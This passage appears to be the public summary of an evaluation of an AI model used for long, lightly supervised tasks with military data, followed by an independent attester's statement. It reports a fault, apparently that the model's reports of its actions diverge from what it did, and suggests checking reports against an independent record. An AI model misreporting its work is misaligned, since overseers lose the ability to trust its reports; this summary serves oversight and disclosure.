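> We have high confidence in this result for the tests and moderate confidence that it applies to real use. One member dissents on real use, because the exercises were too unlike the model's actual work.
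>
> Other models trained to carry out long tasks with little supervision may have the same fault. Developers can check by comparing a model's reports with an independent record of its actions. Qualified laboratories may apply for the full method.
>
> We have withheld the model's identity and exact use, which could help an enemy exploit the fault, and the exercises, which contain real military data. Officials will review both within a year, or sooner if the model leaves service.
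>
> *Attester's statement: I have read both reports. The conclusions, confidence and dissent are the same in each, and the public text describes the scope of the tests fairly. The sponsor did not choose me.*
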